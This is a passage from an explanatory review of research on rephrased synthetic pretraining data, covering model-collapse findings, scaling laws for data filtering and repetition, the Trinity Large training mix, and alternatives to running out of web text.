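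In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style rephrases was consistently about 30%, which generally beat the 50% that WRAP used. For questions and answers, the best share fell from around 50% in small runs toward 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the share for rephrased text. Larger models also tolerated less synthetic text, so these percentages may not apply to models hundreds of times larger.

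Kang and colleagues concluded that rephrased text showed no sign of degradation, while textbooks showed patterns that collapse research predicts. The textbook results only partly match those patterns. If textbooks caused lasting damage, the one-third mixture should not have overtaken web text as training went on. The fitted curves also project that every mixture would reach a lower error than web text alone, given unlimited data and model size. The experiment supports Maini's preference for rephrasing, but it doesn't show that textbooks lead to collapse when enough real text remains.

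### Can a small share do harm?

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic text can do harm without any repetition. When they trained models on mixtures of human and purely synthetic text, performance fell as the synthetic share rose. The synthetic text covered only a small part of the range of human writing and overused certain phrases, and selecting the better examples afterward did little to fix this. They treated rephrasing separately, as a way to improve existing text, so their result is mainly evidence against generator-driven data.

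Zhu and colleagues proposed a remedy that stays even closer to the source, in which a model replaces only individual tokens in human text to which it assigns a high probability. They proved that this keeps the error bounded, but Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the proof assumes the number of edits drops steeply with each generation, while the experiments showed only a slight drop.

Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories, according to Kang and colleagues. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. Collapse here means that adding more data stops improving the model, so a small share of synthetic text could waste a much larger supply of real text. Dohmatob and colleagues' mathematical argument relies on simplified models such as regression, and Kang and colleagues found no such effect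 with rephrased text in much larger experiments.

The theory and the experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they have different targets. In the bell-curve and regression examples, the real data come from exactly the distribution on which the researchers test the model, so synthetic data can only add error. Web pages, however, are a poor sample of what developers want a model to learn, so a cleaner version of a page can be better training material than the original, even if it is a less faithful sample of the web. WRAP showed both effects, improving perplexity on the Pile but making it slightly worse on C4, the source of its pages. That small loss on C4 would count as collapse under the strictest definition, which includes any increase in error on the original data.

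### After the first generation

The experiments on WRAP and BeyondWeb each cover one generation, as do those by Kang and colleagues, so they can't show whether small losses add up over several. WRAP's developers left measuring how much variety their rephrases lost to later work. They also cited evidence that people write less varied text when they use language models, especially models trained to follow instructions, the kind WRAP uses.

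A proper test would train a model on real and rephrased text, use that model as the next rephraser, and repeat this for several generations. It would track rare facts and unusual styles as well as average scores. One version would rephrase the original human documents in every round, and another would rephrase the previous round's output. If models got worse only in the second version, that would support DatologyAI's claim that starting from real documents prevents collapse.

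The second version may be closer to the future of the web. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an internet increasingly full of synthetic text that readers cannot distinguish from human writing. A developer who collects new pages as seed data will then rephrase some text that a model wrote. The supposedly real part of the training mixture will also contain such text, which weakens all three premises. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a fixed model that repeatedly rewrites its own output, leaves open the possibility that sentences become more varied rather than more alike, but they can still lose the facts of the original page.

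Developers can limit the problem by filtering new pages and keeping old ones. *Escaping Collapse*, a theoretical analysis, finds that very little curation is enough for models to keep improving, even if most of the non-synthetic data is poor. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories have large collections from when the web was mostly human-written. Those collections are safe seed data for rephrasing, but they contain nothing about later events and are part of the limited stock that rephrasing is meant to extend.

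## Does better data beat more data, and does that end the worry about running out?

Better data beats more data in short training runs, but in long ones the model sees the best data so often that fresh data of lower quality becomes more useful. Maini helped to establish this in a 2024 study of captioned images. Rephrasing may keep good data useful for longer, because a rewritten page isn't an exact repeat, but it adds few facts that the original pages lack. It therefore helps more with the falling returns from repeated data than with the shortage of new data.

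### How good data wears out

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. One common filter keeps only the tenth of the pairs whose captions fit their images best. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered model did better. By then the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, and the unfiltered model had seen each of its own three or four times.

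To predict where such reversals happen, Goyal and colleagues began with a standard formula for a model's error:

*y* = *a* × *n*^*b* + *d*

Here *y* is the error, *n* the number of samples seen, and *d* the error that would remain after unlimited training. The constant *a* sets the scale and is the same for all data. The exponent *b* is negative and measures how useful the data are, since the further it is below zero, the faster error falls. It was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs, −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth, and −0.14 for the web data as a whole.

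They then assumed that usefulness decays with repetition. After *k* passes over the data, the exponent for the next pass is

*b*ₖ₊₁ = *b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of passes it takes for usefulness to halve. The error after *k* passes is

*y*ₖ = *a* × *n*₁^*b*₁ × (*n*₂/*n*₁)^*b*₂ × … × (*n*ₖ/*n*ₖ₋₁)^*b*ₖ + *d*

where *n*₁ is the number of samples seen by the end of the first pass, *n*₂ by the end of the second, and so on. If a developer mixes several equally large pools of data, the mixture's usefulness on the first pass is the average of theirs, and its half-life is τ times the number of pools.

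Suppose a developer has 10 million excellent pairs (*b* = −0.18) and 10 million average ones (*b* = −0.14), each with a half-life of four passes. With *a* = 1, *d* = 0 and samples counted in millions, the formula gives these errors:

| Samples seen | Excellent pairs only | Both pools |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.59 (2 passes) | 0.62 (1 pass) |
| 200 million | 0.51 (20 passes) | 0.47 (10 passes) |

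The developer should leave out the average pairs on the small budget but include them with ten times the budget, because by the twentieth pass the excellent pairs have less than 4% of their original usefulness.

The fitted curves led to the same kind of advice for the real data. For the best accuracy on ImageNet, an object-recognition test, a developer should keep the top 10% of pairs for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Goyal and colleagues got these curves by fitting each pool separately, without training on the mixtures. Their formula also closely predicted the errors of models that other researchers had trained on up to 34 billion samples.

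These thresholds don't apply to text. A mixture has a longer half-life because CLIP learns by comparing each pair with others, so doubling the data quadruples the possible comparisons. (Without this effect, the mixture in the example would still win, but only by 0.50 to 0.51.) CLIP developers also commonly make 30 to 40 passes over their data, while language model developers rarely make more than three or four. The general point probably does apply to text, since repeated text loses value too. "Quality beats scale" is therefore incomplete advice, because a filter that suits a small training run may be too strict for a large one.

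Rephrasing complicates this choice because it lets a developer reuse good pages without repeating them word for word. How much longer this keeps the pages useful is unknown. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues list scaling laws for synthetic data as future work. They point out that repetition in synthetic data is hard to measure because it comes from the rephrasing model's tendencies and the wording of the prompts.

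### Good pages or fresh pages

The same team tested this choice on a small scale. They started with 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text and compared three ways to add another 10 billion to the training set. Adding a rephrased version of the same text gave an average score of 49.2%. Adding poorer text, a random sample of RedPajama, gave 48.6% when it was rephrased and 45.6% when it was not.

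Maini, Dorna and colleagues concluded that the quality of the seed data matters more than its novelty. But the difference was only 0.6 points, while rephrasing the poor text gained 3.0. The run was also short enough that the model trained on each good page about twice, once in the original and once rephrased, so repetition was unlikely to do harm. The reasoning of Goyal and colleagues suggests that the poorer pages could give better results in a longer run.

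Adding 10 billion tokens of new but ordinary web text helped barely more than a second pass over the good text (45.6% versus 45.5%), which illustrates falling returns. Rephrasing made that same ordinary text useful. Since the web has far more ordinary pages than good ones, this may matter more for the data wall than the slightly higher score from rephrasing good text.

### A smaller model with better data

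Better data can also make up for a smaller model size. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb text averaged 60.8% on the 14 benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on the rival datasets scored from 56.6% to 61.1%, and only the one trained with Nemotron-Synth beat the smaller model. All of them trained on 180 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the smaller model needed about three-eighths as much, and it would also take less compute to run.

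That comparison leaves out the computing time needed to generate 72 billion synthetic tokens, 40% of the training text. Maini and colleagues reported speeds for WRAP that allow a rough estimate. If training time grows in proportion to model size, training would take about 39,000 GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 15,000 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Generating the text would take 24,000, nearly all the time saved by training the smaller model. At the rate Hugging Face reached in 2026, generation would take only about 2,200 hours on newer processors. The omission matters most in the comparison with plain RedPajama, since the other three datasets also included generated text.

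The smaller model's advantage also varied by benchmark. It beat the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Cosmopedia by 6.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 5.2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. On MMLU it scored 37.7% to the larger model's 37.8%, and on HellaSwag it trailed by 4.7 points. Better data may not make up for a larger model's greater capacity to store information from its training data.

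### What rephrasing cannot add

Maini and colleagues acknowledged the main limit of WRAP, writing that synthetic data cannot impart "new knowledge" and can only help a model learn faster. A model can rephrase a boat owner's page about gelcoat many times, but the new versions will contain only what the owner knew.

Their evidence was the set of five specialized tests. The WRAP model, trained on 85 billion tokens of real text and rephrases of it, averaged 45.5%. TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on three passes over a trillion tokens, averaged 45.6%. This is good evidence of WRAP's efficiency, but weak evidence of how much the models knew. On MMLU, the broadest of the five tests, every model in the comparison scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, and guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the test could hardly have detected any extra facts TinyLlama had learned from its much larger training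 set.

The larger models trained on BeyondWeb scored well above chance on MMLU, but little or no better than those trained on other rephrased data. With 8 billion parameters, the BeyondWeb model scored 40.6% and the Nemotron-Synth model 40.0%, a smaller gap than BeyondWeb's average lead of 2.6 points across all the tests. With 3 billion parameters, both scored 37.7%. These results would be expected if the facts come from the source pages, since both datasets began with high-quality web text.

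The limit isn't absolute, since a rephraser can add facts from its own training. These may be new to the model being trained, but the rephraser mostly learned them from existing human text, so they don't enlarge the world's supply of facts. Rephrasing can also help a model retain more of a page. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that models trained on short biographies did better when the training set included rewritten versions of them.

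A developer needs new seed data for knowledge that isn't on the public web. DatologyAI reports that it rephrased Thomson Reuters' legal documents and used them in a later stage of training. The resulting model scored 5 points higher on legal benchmarks than the previous one, using less than 1% of the original pretraining budget. The company gives no score for a model trained on the same documents without rephrasing, so some or all of the gain may have come from access to the documents.

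### Trinity Large

Arcee AI has used rephrased text at a much larger scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. DatologyAI prepared a 20-trillion-token mix for it and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code. DatologyAI made the synthetic web text with methods that build on BeyondWeb. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from the mix.

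DatologyAI says in its primer that more than 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic. It doesn't explain why this differs from the technical report's figure, even though that report also credits its team. The synthetic share was therefore between about 40% and 50%.

Trinity Large shows that a company can produce rephrased text in these quantities and train a large model on it. It is harder to tell how much the rephrased text helped, because Sirovatka and colleagues cite the model's benchmark results as evidence for the data curation as a whole, which also included filtering and a shift toward math and code late in training. DatologyAI was also not short of text overall, since the remaining 10 to 12 trillion tokens were a small part of the 60 to 150 trillion that Epoch AI's figures imply without repeats. The company presumably rephrased good pages because it expected this to help more than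 adding the pages it had left out.

### Other answers to scarcity

DatologyAI is mainly concerned with falling returns, but Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, spoke about data running out at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said, according to press coverage republished by Low (2024). He compared the internet's text to fossil fuel and expected pretraining in its current form to end, although he thought existing data could still take AI further. McKay, in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, reports that he expected the next systems to reason and act more independently. Rephrasing is compatible with this view because it gets more out of a stock of data that has stopped growing.

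In *We aren't running out of training data*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued that only open data was running out and that the leading companies weren't short of data. He pointed to their record capital spending as a sign of confidence. They could also license private text and generate their own data. For Lambert, scarcity is mainly a matter of access. Rephrasing could help developers who can't afford licenses, because small open models do it well, but the BeyondWeb recipe is of little help to them while DatologyAI keeps it private.

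Another option is to use more compute on the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, observe that compute for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%. They tested how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. With the usual settings, extra passes and extra parameters eventually made the model worse because it memorized the training text. To improve the results, they raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorizing, to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the two changes together improved results as much as having 5.17 times as much data would.

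This directly addresses the problem of running out of data and requires no text from another model. But 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock of public text, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation. If the gain does persist, a fivefold improvement covers about 20 months of growth at the recent rate of 2.7-fold a year.

The result also means that rephrasing has to beat a stronger baseline. Researchers usually compare synthetic text with repeated real text, but repetition performs worse than it could if they leave weight decay at an ordinary level. WRAP's developers set it to 0.01, while Kim and colleagues' largest models did best at 3.2. The difference probably mattered little for WRAP, whose models had far more text per parameter. It would matter in the experiment needed to study the data wall, with very little real text and many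 passes over it. The two approaches can also be combined. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses synthetic text from an outside generator along with repetition, stronger regularization (such as weight decay) and averaging across models.

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made synthetic data without using an outside model to generate text. They searched a fixed collection for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one from the other. They then had it write new documents based on ones in the collection, and trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together. The model did more than paraphrase. From a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, it produced an essay on espresso machines.

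In the smaller of two experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 200 billion tokens with only 10 billion tokens of real text available. Repeating that text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 47.7% on question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with synthetic documents raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and training instead on 200 billion tokens of unique real text raised it by 5.5. The synthetic documents therefore gave 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion tokens of real text and a trillion tokens of training, they gave 48%, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text. Yang and colleagues report a best result of 60% in a 2026 version that also covers a 6-billion-parameter model.

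Like Kim and colleagues, they were studying what happens when real text runs out, and their experiment tested this much more harshly than BeyondWeb's, which only halved the real text. At least 40% of the benefit of more text was still missing. Automated checks also found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

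Yang and colleagues also object to methods like BeyondWeb, arguing that when a stronger model writes the training text, the new model improves quickly but soon levels off near its teacher's ability. DatologyAI's rephraser comparisons could not have revealed such a ceiling, because it trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, far less training than the rephrasers had received. Maini would presumably reply that the rephraser supplies the wording while the page supplies the facts, so a weak rephraser need not hold back a strong model. Testing that would require training a model well past its rephraser's ability, which any laboratory trying to build the world's best model would have to do.
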